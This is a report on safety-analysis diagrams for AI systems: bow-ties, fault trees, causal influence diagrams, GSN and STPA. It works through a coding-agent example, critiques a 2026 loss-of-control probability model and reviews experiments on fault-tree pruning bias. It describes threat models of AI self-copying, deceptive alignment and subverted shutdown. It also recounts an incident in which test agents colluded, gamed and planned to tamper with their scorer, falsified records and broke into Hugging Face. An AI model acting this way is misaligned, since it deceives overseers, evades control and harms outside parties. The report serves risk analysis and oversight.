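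A failed barrier does not count as a threat. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car with broken brakes, which cannot go out of control while parked in a garage. The threat is driving at speed, and the brakes are a barrier against it. By the same rule, "the tests did not run" should not be listed as a threat to the coding agent's customers, because skipped tests do no harm unless the agent has also written something harmful.

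### The coding agent's bow-tie

A first drawing of the coding agent example might have three lines on the left of the top event and two on the right:

| Threat or consequence | Barriers on its line |
|---|---|
| Threat: the agent misunderstands its task | Automated tests, human reviewer |
| Threat: the agent deliberately hides harmful code | Automated tests, human reviewer |
| Threat: the agent obeys an attacker's instructions hidden in a bug report | Screening of bug reports, automated tests, human reviewer |
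| Consequence: customers cannot pay | Payment alarm that restores the previous version |
| Consequence: customer data leak | Monitor that cuts off unusual data transfers |

This drawing breaks the independence rule because the reviewer sees the test results before deciding. The author can merge the tests and the reviewer into one barrier, which leaves the first two threats with a single barrier each, or the company can change the process so that the reviewer judges the code before seeing the test results. Under the rule, someone must deal with the dependence before the diagram is finished.

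In practice, many bow-ties contain barriers that are not independent, according to *Barrier Diagram (bow tie) Quality Issues for Operating Managers*, and a company's management or safety culture can weaken several supposedly separate barriers at once. In *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018) reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 preventive and 32 mitigating barriers, and warn that so many barriers give managers a false sense of security. Applying the rules for barriers properly usually leaves one to five on a threat line.

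A diagram that follows the rules can still hide a dependence between barriers. CCPS defines independence only for barriers on the same line, so an author can draw one safeguard on several lines. The coding agent's bow-tie has seven boxes on its left side but only three different safeguards. If the reviewer starts to skim, the review barrier weakens on all three of its lines at once, yet nothing in the drawing connects the three boxes.

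### Bow-ties for AI since 2023

Koessler and Schuett recommended the method to AI companies in 2023 and sketched two examples. In one, the top event is a model copying itself during or just after training. The causes include the model gaining access to the training software or to spare hardware, and persuading a person to grant that access. The preventive barriers include disconnecting the computers from outside networks and requiring several people to approve access. One consequence is that the off-switch doesn't stop the copies. The mitigating barriers include automatic detection of copies and an incident response plan.

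In the other example, users get around a model's query limits, for instance by opening several accounts or stealing access keys. They might then train their own model on the answers. The mitigating barriers include alerts for unusual usage and suspension of the offending accounts.

In the first example, Koessler and Schuett put access controls on both sides of the top event, to stop the model copying itself and to limit the harm if it does. But a model that has copied itself has probably got past some of those controls, so they are less likely to work the second time. Koessler and Schuett acknowledged that bow-ties ignore interactions between causes, consequences and controls. They also cautioned that drawing one often only records what people already know, and that a detailed diagram would be useful to an attacker.

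Researchers have since used bow-ties for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt bow-ties and other classical tools to advanced AI, and sketch a bow-tie about a human losing effective control over a powerful agent. The 35 IBM developers in *The Perils of Agency* drew bow-ties because the interviewers asked them to, so the study does not show that developers use the method in their ordinary work.

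The IBM interviews also suggest why it is hard to make barriers independent with AI. Fourteen developers checked their agents' work with validation steps, some of which used another language model as the judge. Seventeen worried that their controls were inconsistent, partly because many of the controls relied on language models. An author can draw such a check as a separate barrier even if it misses the same problems as the agent.

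### A bow-tie that puts the chance of losing control at 12.8%

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026), posted in June 2026, assigns a number to every part of a bow-tie. The top event is that humans lose control, by 2070, of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategy. There are six threats:

- an AI that repeatedly improves itself
- an AI that seeks power and resources
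- deceptive alignment
- values that become locked in and that nobody can correct
- subverted shutdown mechanisms
- malicious use by people

The six consequences are infrastructure collapse, social and economic breakdown, resource shortages, permanent lock-in of non-human values, human marginalisation or extinction, and cascading global failures. Every line has two or three barriers.

Each threat has a base rate, which is its probability before any barriers act, and each barrier has a failure rate. The probability that a threat leads to the top event is its base rate multiplied by the failure rates of all the barriers on its line. For deceptive alignment, the most likely values are 0.20 for the threat, 0.60 for corrigibility training (which teaches a model to accept correction), 0.50 for interpretability and monitoring, and 0.45 for "scalable alignment techniques":

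0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

The results for all six lines add up to 12.4%. This assumes that no two threats occur together, but treating them as independent would lower the total only to 11.8%.

The model represents uncertainty by replacing each number with a triangular distribution, defined by its lowest, most likely and highest values. Over 1,000 rounds of random draws, the median result is 12.8%, and 90% of results lie between 11.3% and 14.4%. The paper treats this narrow interval as a sign of robustness, although it also cites a range of 10% to 80% from one set of expert estimates.

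Many of the inputs have a weak basis. The 60% failure rate for keeping an AI inside a sealed computing environment comes partly from informal role-playing games, in which a person playing an AI tried to talk a human guard into letting it out. The paper infers the 18% base rate for power-seeking from a survey whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5%. Several other inputs draw on experts' overall estimates of AI catastrophe, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in ten for unaligned AI. The paper presents its result's agreement with expert opinion as support, but some agreement is to be expected when the same opinions supply the inputs.

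The choice of threats also breaks a rule of bow-tie construction, which is that the failure of a barrier should not be listed as a threat. A shutdown mechanism is a barrier. Its failure leads to a loss of control only if the AI also does something that people want to stop, just as broken brakes cause a crash only if the car is moving.

### Repeated barriers and the width of the interval

The left side of this bow-tie has 17 barrier boxes but only 11 different barriers. Scalable alignment techniques appear on three lines, against self-improvement, deceptive alignment and value lock-in. Limits on computing power and model size also appear on three, and interpretability and international governance on two each. The simulation draws a separate random value for each box, so in a single run alignment techniques might work well against deceptive alignment and badly against value lock-in, even though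 the uncertainty is mostly about whether the techniques work at all.

To see how this affects the interval, suppose a smaller model has three threats, each with a base rate of 0.2 and one barrier. The barrier's failure rate has a triangular distribution from 0.3 to 0.8, with its peak at 0.55. The average total is 3 × 0.2 × 0.55, or 0.33.

The variance of a symmetrical triangular distribution is the square of half its width, divided by 6. Half the width is 0.25 here, so the variance is 0.0104 and the standard deviation is 0.102. Multiplying by the base rate gives each line a standard deviation of 0.0204. If the three barriers are independent, a good draw on one line often offsets a bad draw on another, and the standard deviation of the total is only √3 times that of one line. If they are really one barrier, all three lines rise and fall together, and the standard deviation of the total is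 three times that of one line.

| | Three independent barriers | One barrier drawn three times |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Standard deviation | 0.035 | 0.061 |
| 90% interval (approximate) | 0.27 to 0.39 | 0.23 to 0.43 |

The interval is too narrow because the model counts one uncertainty as three separate ones, which partly cancel out. The average does not change, so checking the central estimate would not reveal the mistake.

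In the June 2026 model, repeated barriers have a smaller effect because each barrier's range is narrower and the lines contain other uncertain inputs. If every input varies independently, the model's listed ranges imply a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. Drawing one value for each of the four repeated barriers, and using it wherever that barrier appears, increases this to about 1.4 points.

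The threat rates matter more. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, setting all six to the bottom of their ranges lowered the probability of losing control to 8.2%, and setting them all to the top raised it to 17.9%. This spread is about three times as wide as the published interval, but the two are not directly comparable because the sensitivity test uses extreme values that would rarely occur together if the rates were independent.

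But we have good reason to expect the rates to move together, because five of the six threats require an AI to become capable and badly aligned, and all five become less likely if such systems prove impossible to build by 2070. If all six rates rise and fall in step, and each repeated barrier has the same value wherever it appears, the standard deviation is about 2.3 points and the 90% interval runs from roughly 9% to 17%. This interval still assumes that the paper's ranges for the individual inputs are right.

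Dependence between barriers on the same line would also change the central estimate, as it did for the coding agent's tests and reviewer. An AI skilled at deception might defeat corrigibility training, monitoring and alignment techniques in the same way. In the worst case, the other two barriers would fail whenever the alignment techniques did. The deceptive alignment line would then contribute 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09, more than three times the original 0.027. Touzet and colleagues argue that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

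### The severity score

The right side of the bow-tie gives an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10. The abstract describes this score as conditional on the top event, in which humans have lost control, and concludes that mitigation is effective in most scenarios.

The stated formula does not match that description. For each of the six consequence lines, it multiplies the probability of the top event by the failure rates of the barriers on that line and the severity of the consequence, then adds the results. The score therefore already accounts for the roughly 87% chance that nobody loses control.

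The listed inputs confirm this. Without the probability of the top event, the six lines add up to about 14.1, and multiplying by 12.8% gives 1.8, close to the published score. A conditional score would be about 14, above the top of the scale, because the formula adds up consequences that can occur together. The published severity interval, 1.75 to 1.96, also seems too narrow. It extends only about 6% either side of the median, while the interval for the top event extends about 12%. A score that included the top event's uncertainty should vary at least as much as the top event does, so the simulation may have used a fixed probability for it.

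The model's numbers are much less reassuring about what follows a loss of control. The barriers against human marginalisation or extinction have failure rates of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50, so all three fail about 23% of the time. If the six consequence lines are independent, at least one consequence gets past its barriers about 85% of the time, and the mildest of the six has a severity of 7.

The diagram also joins all six threat lines at a single top event, so the calculation on the right side cannot depend on which threat caused the loss of control. One of the barriers against extinction is a global emergency shutdown, which the model assigns a 70% failure rate whatever the cause. If the cause was an AI that had subverted its shutdown mechanisms, the rate should be close to 100%.

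### Owners, condition and strength

These errors come from using a bow-tie for calculations, but most companies draw one to help staff manage barriers. Manton and colleagues, who promote the method, say that operators, technicians and managers struggle with hundreds of pages of hazard analysis, and that a bow-tie shows them the threats and their own part in controlling them on one page. They also report anecdotes that British safety inspectors find reports with bow-ties easier to follow.

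An author can also record an owner for each barrier, the one role responsible for keeping it working. In the coding agent example, an engineering manager might own the review and a security manager the lock on the test code. An auditor then knows whom to question about each barrier and can easily notice a missing owner.

Barriers in AI do seem to lack named owners. Fifteen of the 35 developers in *The Perils of Agency* described having limited ownership of risks that came from parts other teams had built, or that they considered outside their role. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team did not consider a priority. Carlucci and colleagues searched regulations and AI developers' published safety documents, and found no named person or body responsible for four tasks: setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a deployment,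 and reporting incidents. Companies may have assigned these tasks internally, but outsiders cannot tell. On a bow-tie diagram, the authority to pause a deployment would be an important mitigating barrier with no named owner.

A bow-tie shows less about how good its barriers are, since strong and weak barriers normally have the same symbol. Manton and colleagues give the example of a water curtain that works for only half of wind directions and reduces the effect of an ammonia leak by 70% when it does. If every wind direction is equally likely, the curtain prevents about a third of the harm on average, but it looks the same on the diagram as a blast wall. One IBM developer listed a disclaimer about possible mistakes as a control and called it "a crappy solution". Authors can label each barrier with its type. Physical barriers that work just by being there are usually the strongest, and those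 that depend entirely on people are usually the weakest. By that ranking, the coding agent's reviewer is the weakest kind of barrier, although the company relies on it on all three threat lines.

Strength is also different from condition, which is how well a barrier works now compared with its design. Johnson and colleagues recommend showing condition with colours: green for effective, yellow for partially effective, red for not effective and white for no data. They advise against numerical scores, which take a lot of time and which staff can manipulate. Each colour reflects the last inspection, so a barrier can appear green because of a check made months or years earlier. Keeping the colour current for the coding agent's reviewer would require regular trials with planted faults.

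A system with several possible accidents needs several bow-ties. The coding agent could leak customer data through a command it runs while working, without any harmful change reaching customers, so that leak belongs in a second diagram. Johnson and colleagues estimate that a large refinery needs 20 to 30 bow-ties, but find that too many confuse staff. The same reviewer or monitoring system may appear in several diagrams, and someone has to remember to update each one when that barrier weakens.

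## Which failures each diagram can show

Drawing a system in several notations and keeping the drawings current is worth the effort only if they show different failures. The table below compares the four notations on the eight failure modes. It covers the standard form of each notation, including GSN's symbols for challenges, but not extensions such as dynamic fault trees and mechanised causal graphs.

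"Shown by the rules of the notation" means someone who draws the system accurately and follows the rules will find the failure, even if nobody suspected it. "Shown only if the author adds it" means the notation has a symbol for the failure, and adding it changes the result, but the author has to think of the failure first. "Cannot be expressed" means the result is the same with or without the failure, whatever the author writes in the boxes.

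| Failure mode | CID | GSN | Fault tree | Bow-tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over one's own scoring | Shown by the rules of the notation | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it |
| A learned goal that differs from the drawn objective | Cannot be expressed | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it |
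| Sandbagging | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it |
| Common-cause failure | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown by the rules of the notation | Cannot be expressed |
| Slow weakening of a safeguard | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Cannot be expressed | Shown only if the author adds it |
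| Several agents acting together | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it |
| Harm although every part works as specified | Shown only if the author adds it | Shown only if the author adds it | Cannot be expressed | Shown only if the author adds it |
| A hazard nobody listed | Cannot be expressed | Cannot be expressed | Cannot be expressed | Cannot be expressed |

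In 22 of the 32 cells, the result depends on whether the author thinks of the failure. GSN has the fewest gaps because a goal can contain any claim. For the same reason, its rules never lead authors to a failure they had not already considered.

### Cells that a reader might dispute

The rules for CIDs show influence over scoring because every CID needs a utility node. Even the simplest chain for the coding agent shows that the agent gains by influencing the test result and the reviewer's approval. Nothing prompts the author to include the test code, though, so the author still has to work out how the agent might exert that influence. A finished diagram in any of the other three notations may omit scoring entirely.

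Adding a second utility node to a CID would not show a wrongly learned goal. An agent in a CID maximises the total of its utilities, so the diagram would describe an agent that wants both goals achieved. Two separate CIDs could show the two possible agents, but neither would show that the company rewarded one goal and the agent learned another.

People credit fault trees with showing common-cause failures because the calculation can identify a shared cause that the analysts missed. If two people work on separate branches and both list the same power supply, the minimal cut sets will show that its failure is enough to disable both systems. If neither person lists the shared cause, the tree treats the branches as independent.

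GSN has no symbol for dependent evidence, but an author can add a goal stating that the tests and the reviewer miss different faults. A reader can then challenge that goal, and if the challenge succeeds, the claim above it loses support.

The bow-tie gets a low mark for common-cause failure because it has no way to show a dependence between barriers. Its rules are the only ones that require safeguards to be independent, and they tell the author to remove any dependence, but not how to draw one that remains. If nobody notices the dependence, the diagram looks the same as if the barriers were independent.

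An analyst can raise the reviewer's miss rate in a fault tree, but the tree can't show whether the reviewer became careless over time or always was. A causal influence diagram (CID) can show the decline and its cause by covering several months, with an arrow from each month's approvals to the reviewer's strictness the next month.

Harm that occurs without a failed part does not fit the logic of a fault tree. If the tree has only AND and OR gates and none of the basic events occurs, the top event cannot occur. An analyst could add "the response comes too late" as a basic event, but that would count a response that met its specification as a failure. Carlucci and colleagues make the same objection to bow-ties, but it is less convincing there. A threat in a bow-tie can be a normal activity, such as driving at speed, and a response that always comes too late does not qualify as a barrier. An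 analyst who leaves that response out will draw a threat line with no effective barrier.

An "other" box in a fault tree or a completeness assumption in GSN is a useful way to acknowledge that some hazards may be unlisted, but it looks the same whether or not any are missing.

### STPA and late responses

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is better suited to harm that occurs while every part works. It treats an accident as a loss of control, in which a system leaves its safe limits because the people and machines meant to keep it there did not. Its diagram, called a control structure, places controllers above the things they control. Downward arrows are control actions, such as commands, and upward arrows are feedback. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a controller can be an algorithm, a person or an organisation. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) also includes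 staff training and government regulation.

The analysis has four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards (system states that could lead to those losses), draws the control structure, asks how each control action could become unsafe, and looks for reasons this might happen.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an on-call engineer can withdraw any change from the payment software. An alarm checks for faulty payments every 10 minutes, the engineer has 15 minutes to respond, and the software sends a batch of payments to the bank every 20 minutes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* gives four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and each applies to withdrawing a change:

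| Problem with the control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when necessary | The engineer leaves in place a change that charges customers twice |
| Given when unnecessary | The engineer withdraws a security fix after a false alarm |
| Given at the wrong time | The engineer withdraws a faulty change after a batch of wrong payments has gone to the bank |
| Continued for the wrong length of time | The engineer stops the withdrawal when only half the servers have the old version back |

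The timing problem can occur even when no part fails. The alarm and the engineer can both meet their targets and still take 25 minutes, which is long enough for at least one batch to leave. The analyst therefore adds a constraint that the engineer must be able to withdraw a change before its payments reach the bank. The company could meet this constraint by holding each batch for 30 minutes.

Carlucci and colleagues found a similar problem in their model of an AI company. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and a coding agent. The engineer and the agent are also controlled. In one unsafe control action, the safety team stops the agent only after it has done something harmful. This could happen if the decision procedure takes too long, or if the warning sits in a queue or gets lost.

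The control structure does not show the delay in the payments example. It would look the same if the alarm took one second instead of 10 minutes. The analyst finds the delay by asking about the timing of every control action, so a reviewer who sees the diagram without the resulting list of unsafe actions could easily miss it.

Gradual change is also hard to see in a control structure. To study it, Carlucci and colleagues used the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine. In one of their patterns, exceptions to access rules accumulate, someone removes monitoring rules that never catch anything, and the amount of code to review grows while the review requirements stay the same. Each adjustment may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures, and together they reduce safety. In another pattern, the reviewer receives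 the agent's explanation along with the code, and so tends to check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its safeguards.

A control structure shows the intended commands and feedback, so it omits an unofficial channel between two agents unless the analyst suspects one. The *STAMP/STPA* paper leaves collusion between agents out of its scope. A CID would show what an agent gains by disobeying, but the arrows in a control structure do not. They also do not show how likely any problem is. Carlucci and colleagues did not rank their findings because they had no operational data, and they expect different analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources. The *STAMP/STPA* paper also acknowledges that STPA cannot guarantee finding every hazard and that,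 to its authors' knowledge, no other technique can either.

### The Hugging Face break-in

A real incident is a harder test of the table. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate environments, but they could all install software from one shared internal service. About 1,200 of them used that service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

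Many of these agents had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the correct string without exploiting anything. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a string obtained this way. So they set out to deceive the scorer or tamper with it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI did not use such a check, so submitting the string would have been enough to pass.

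Accounts of the agents' motive differ. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early explanation that the agents wanted to steal solutions, and OpenAI's August technical report still describes the attack that way. METR has better evidence because it analysed the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. But OpenAI limited the period that METR could examine, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. METR also relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran the same model.

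**The value of scoring information.** A CID of the test would have needed a node for the score. Adding a node for the scoring method, with an arrow to the score, would have shown that the agent gains by learning the method. If knowing the method guarantees a pass, it raises the agent's chance from 80% to 100% on a task it can pass honestly four times in five, and from zero to 100% on an impossible task. The arrows would not show this difference, but asking how much the information was worth could have led an analyst to the impossible tasks.

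An accurate CID would also have been misleading. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so the diagram would have had no arrow from the transcript to the score and would have shown no incentive to alter the transcript. METR nevertheless found falsified records of tool use, all small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a commenter noted that the published code for ExploitGym does penalise answers obtained by an unintended route. It was therefore reasonable for the agents to expect a penalty, and an analyst trying to predict their behaviour should have drawn the scorer they expected.

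A GSN argument that the test was safe could easily have included "each agent works in isolation" as an assumption, which needs no support. If it had been a goal, the argument would have needed evidence that agents could not reach one another through the shared service. METR's understanding is that the service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart, so this evidence would have been hard to produce.

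**Isolation as a barrier.** A bow-tie with "an agent gains access to systems outside the test" as its top event would have had isolation on the left, and the analyst would have had to ask whether its safeguards were independent. OpenAI used the shared service to reduce direct contact with the internet, but the service also connected the agents to one another and became their main route out. On the right, the analyst would have looked for a barrier that detected an escape and stopped the agents. The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI later ran the automated review system from its products on a sample of records from the incident. The system would have flagged many dangerous actions, but the test had not included it.

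**Independence between agents.** Drawing a fault tree would have prompted someone to ask whether one agent's success could help another. Suppose that an attack requires three discoveries, and that each of 1,200 agents independently has a one in 1,000 chance of making each one. If the agents are isolated, a single agent has to make all three, and the chance that at least one does is about one in 830,000. If they share what they learn, different agents can make different discoveries. The chance that at least one agent makes a given discovery is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, so the chance that the group makes all three is about 34%.

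Both trees have the same basic events with the same probabilities, but their gates are in a different order. The tree for isolated agents has an OR gate joining 1,200 AND gates, while the tree for agents that share discoveries has an AND gate joining three OR gates. The numbers are invented, but METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent probably could not have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others.

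These questions are much easier to ask after the incident. The software flaw that let the agents reach the internet was previously unknown, so no notation would have revealed it. Few analysts would have predicted that agents would attack another company to learn about a scorer.

The messages between agents were more foreseeable. According to OpenAI's report, an agent left a note on the shared service on May 12 asking others for a missing file. Other agents began leaving notes too, and by late May an internal team had noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access. On June 27, staff responding to an alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after finding that agents had gained administrator access to the shared service, OpenAI took it offline and replaced it. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

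By then, the company had evidence that its agents were not isolated. A GSN author who knew about that evidence could have challenged the assumption without special foresight. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or appreciate its importance. The diagram would have helped only if someone who knew about the board had updated it. STPA might have helped, because an analyst would have asked what could prevent someone from stopping the test when necessary, and what information that person needed.

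The incident is consistent with the table, since most of these findings depend on an author adding the right node, goal or event. But the incident cannot show how often analysts would do so in practice. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), hazard analysis has a well-established literature, but researchers have so far applied it comparatively little to the most capable AI systems.

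### Matching tools to scenarios

Touzet and colleagues take a more practical approach to the choice of diagram. Their December 2025 paper pairs several risk analysis tools with an AI scenario for each:

| Tool | How the analyst works | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Backwards from an unwanted event | AI-generated disinformation destabilises a democratic election |
| Event tree | Forwards from one event, through yes-or-no branches | A developer releases a model that can create convincing phishing schemes, without enough safeguards |
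| Failure mode and effects analysis | Through each part and the ways it could fail | Training on human feedback produces deceptive alignment |
| Preliminary hazard analysis | Through a broad list of hazards, early in the design | A proposed AI system allocates public services |
| Bow-tie | Outwards from one event to its causes and consequences | People lose effective control over a powerful AI agent |
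| STPA | Through each control action and its feedback | An automated check approves a disguised request for a dangerous laboratory procedure, and the human override comes too late |

The pairings are reasonable starting points. An analyst worried about one outcome can work backwards from it, and someone deciding whether to release a model can work forwards from the release. But the table pairs each tool with a different scenario, so it cannot show what one tool would reveal that another would miss. It also leaves out CIDs, and the paper treats safety cases separately.

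A fault tree must specify how its branches combine, which the election example leaves unclear. It lists convincing fake media "AND" a failure of human oversight "OR" targeted delivery to voters "OR" amplification by recommendation algorithms, without grouping the conditions. Amplification alone destabilises the election on one reading, while on another the fake media are always necessary, along with one of the other three conditions. These readings have different minimal cut sets, so an analyst would have to settle which is meant before choosing a safeguard.

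### What gets lost between diagrams

Touzet and colleagues recommend using several tools together and feeding the results of risk analysis into safety cases, but they object to using a safety case in place of that analysis. Someone building a safety case looks for evidence to support a claim and need not trace every path to an accident. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's concern that a persuasive case can hide accident scenarios that nobody has examined. Feeding the analysis into the case reduces this danger, but information can be lost in the transfer.

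When an analyst moves a finding from a CID to a fault tree, an incentive becomes a fixed probability. "The agent rewrites the tests" might become a basic event with a probability of one in 1,000. If the company later gives the agent harder tasks, the agent has more to gain by cheating, but the fault tree doesn't show that the number needs to change.

A bow-tie has no AND gate, so an analyst who converts a fault tree into one can lose part of the tree's logic. For the coding agent, a threat line with two barriers can represent a harmful change that gets past the tests and the reviewer for unrelated reasons. The bow-tie has no way to show the more likely route, in which the tests miss the change and the reviewer, trusting the tests, misses it too. The analyst could list misplaced trust as a degradation factor on the reviewer, but the diagram would not show that it makes the two safeguards fail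 together.

The most information may be lost when a whole fault tree becomes one evidence node in GSN. Suppose the coding agent submits 10,000 changes a year and the company accepts at most three harmful releases a year. If the safeguards share a fifth of their failures, the fault tree predicts 2.64 harmful releases a year. The company then adds a solution labelled "Fault tree analysis: 2.64 harmful releases per year" beneath the goal that releases are acceptably safe.

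The prediction is within the limit, but the node does not show how small a change would push it over. The prediction would reach the limit of three a year if the shared fraction rose from 20% to about 24%. A trial with 1,000 planted faults should produce about 26 joint misses at 20% and about 30 at 24%. Chance alone would typically move the count by about five, so the trial could not reliably distinguish an acceptable fraction from an unacceptable one. A reviewer would have to open the fault tree to see that the conclusion depends on this uncertain fraction.

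The same evidence might also appear twice in the GSN diagram. Suppose the company estimated the miss rates from its test results and the reviewer's past decisions. If it also cites those records elsewhere in the diagram, the records look like separate support for the fault tree's result, but an error in them would undermine all three solutions.

The company could keep more of the analysis by adding a goal that no more than 24% of the failures are shared and citing the planted-fault trial as evidence. A reviewer could then challenge the trial directly. STPA findings are easier to transfer because they are already written as requirements. For example, "The engineer can withdraw a faulty change before its payments reach the bank" can become a GSN goal unchanged, with measured response times as evidence.

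## Experiments on what people miss in fault trees

An author who suspects a fault tree is incomplete can add a box labelled "other", as Barrett and Baum did in their model of an AI catastrophe. The box helps only if readers give it enough weight, and experiments since 1978 have found that they usually give it too little. Psychologists call this pruning bias because the experimenters removed branches from a finished tree and asked people to judge what was left.

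### A car that fails to start

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the original experiments in 1978, in *Fault Trees: Sensitivity of Estimated Failure Probabilities to Problem Representation*. They also described the method and main results in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980).

The tree's top event was a car failing to start and delaying a trip by at least a minute. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. Smaller boxes gave specific causes, such as lights left on or too little fuel. A seventh branch was labeled "All Other Problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 delays each branch would cause.

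One group of students saw the full tree, a second saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and a third saw it without the battery, fuel and engine branches. Every version kept the "other" branch, and the instructions warned that the named categories probably did not cover everything. A student who fully allowed for the missing branches would have added those branches' share to "other". The researchers also tested 29 professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

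The table gives the average percentage for each branch. The last row is the share "other" should have received, which is the total that people with the full tree gave to "other" and the missing branches.

| Branch | 93 students, full tree | 29 students, pruned tree | 26 students, other pruned tree | 13 mechanics, full tree | 16 mechanics, pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | Missing | 41.0 | 48.3 |
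| Starting system | 19.5 | Missing | 35.7 | 10.8 | Missing |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | Missing | 9.6 | About 23 |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | Missing | 34.3 | 24.8 | Missing |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | Missing | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Mischief | 5.1 | Missing | 7.3 | 2.5 | Missing |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 | 6.0 | 21.5 |
| What "other" should have received | | 46.8 | 61.1 | | 44.1 |

The starting, ignition and mischief branches carried 39 points in the full tree. When they were missing, the students' figure for "other" should have grown sixfold, but it less than doubled. Only about 6 of the 39 points moved to "other", and the rest went to the remaining branches. When the battery, fuel and engine branches were missing instead, about 15 of 53 points moved to "other".

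Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as lay people, but their figures suggest a somewhat larger difference. Mechanics gave "other" about half of what it should have received, while students with the same pruned tree gave it 30% of what it should have received. The groups of mechanics were small, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

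The researchers took the correct share for "other" from other people's estimates, not from repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on the drawing, but not that the full tree produced accurate answers.

A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree judged the car less likely to fail to start. This finding matters more for safety than the first, because leaving causes out of a diagram can lower a reader's estimate of the total risk as well as make the remaining causes seem more likely.

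The researchers also varied how they drew the causes they did include. Adding detail beneath a branch made little difference, because people could judge from its name alone how troublesome it would look with all its causes listed. But when the researchers drew a set of problems as two branches instead of one, for example by separating the distributor from the rest of the ignition system, people blamed those problems for about 30% more failures. An author might split a branch this way only to fit the boxes on the page.

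### Recall, ambiguity and trust

Slovic and colleagues explained the missing weight by availability, the tendency to judge something as likely if examples come easily to mind. The words "ignition system" remind a reader of worn spark plugs, but "all other problems" brings nothing particular to mind.

If so, helping people think of more causes should reduce the bias. In 1988, Dubé-Rioux and Russo replicated the effect with managers, then reduced it by having the managers generate further causes before judging.

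Two other explanations were still plausible. A cause can fit more than one branch, so a reader who sees no starting-system branch might count a bad connection to the starter motor as a battery problem. Readers may also trust the author to have named every important cause, in which case it would be sensible for them to give "other" a small figure.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. To test credibility, they varied how credible the tree's cover story was. To distinguish availability from ambiguity, they observed which causes people generated and, in a separate task, how people sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and that ambiguity made the problem worse whenever a tree's designer could not remove the ambiguity. Subjects had clear expectations of what a credible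 fault tree looked like, but credibility accounted for none of the missing weight.

The finding on trust may not extend to a safety case, because a reader who knows that a company's best engineers spent months on a hazard list has more reason to trust the list than a participant reading a cover story in an experiment.

Later work also complicated the advice to generate more causes. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four experiments on experts and laymen. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not adjust fully for what was missing. In another experiment, people who had to generate more reasons for a failure gave "other" a smaller share than people who generated fewer. They found the long list hard to produce and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other causes were rare.

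The last two experiments suggest a way to reconcile this result with the one from managers, which seems to contradict it. People with little knowledge of the subject relied on how easy recall felt, while people with more knowledge relied on what they recalled, so managers judging a familiar subject could benefit from a longer list. Listing ways a coding agent could cause harm might similarly help a security engineer but mislead a board member who struggles to think of a fifth.

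### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed that people start by giving every listed possibility an equal probability, then adjust too little for what they know. This explanation does not depend on memory. It means that people's answers depend on how the possibilities are divided, an effect known as partition dependence.

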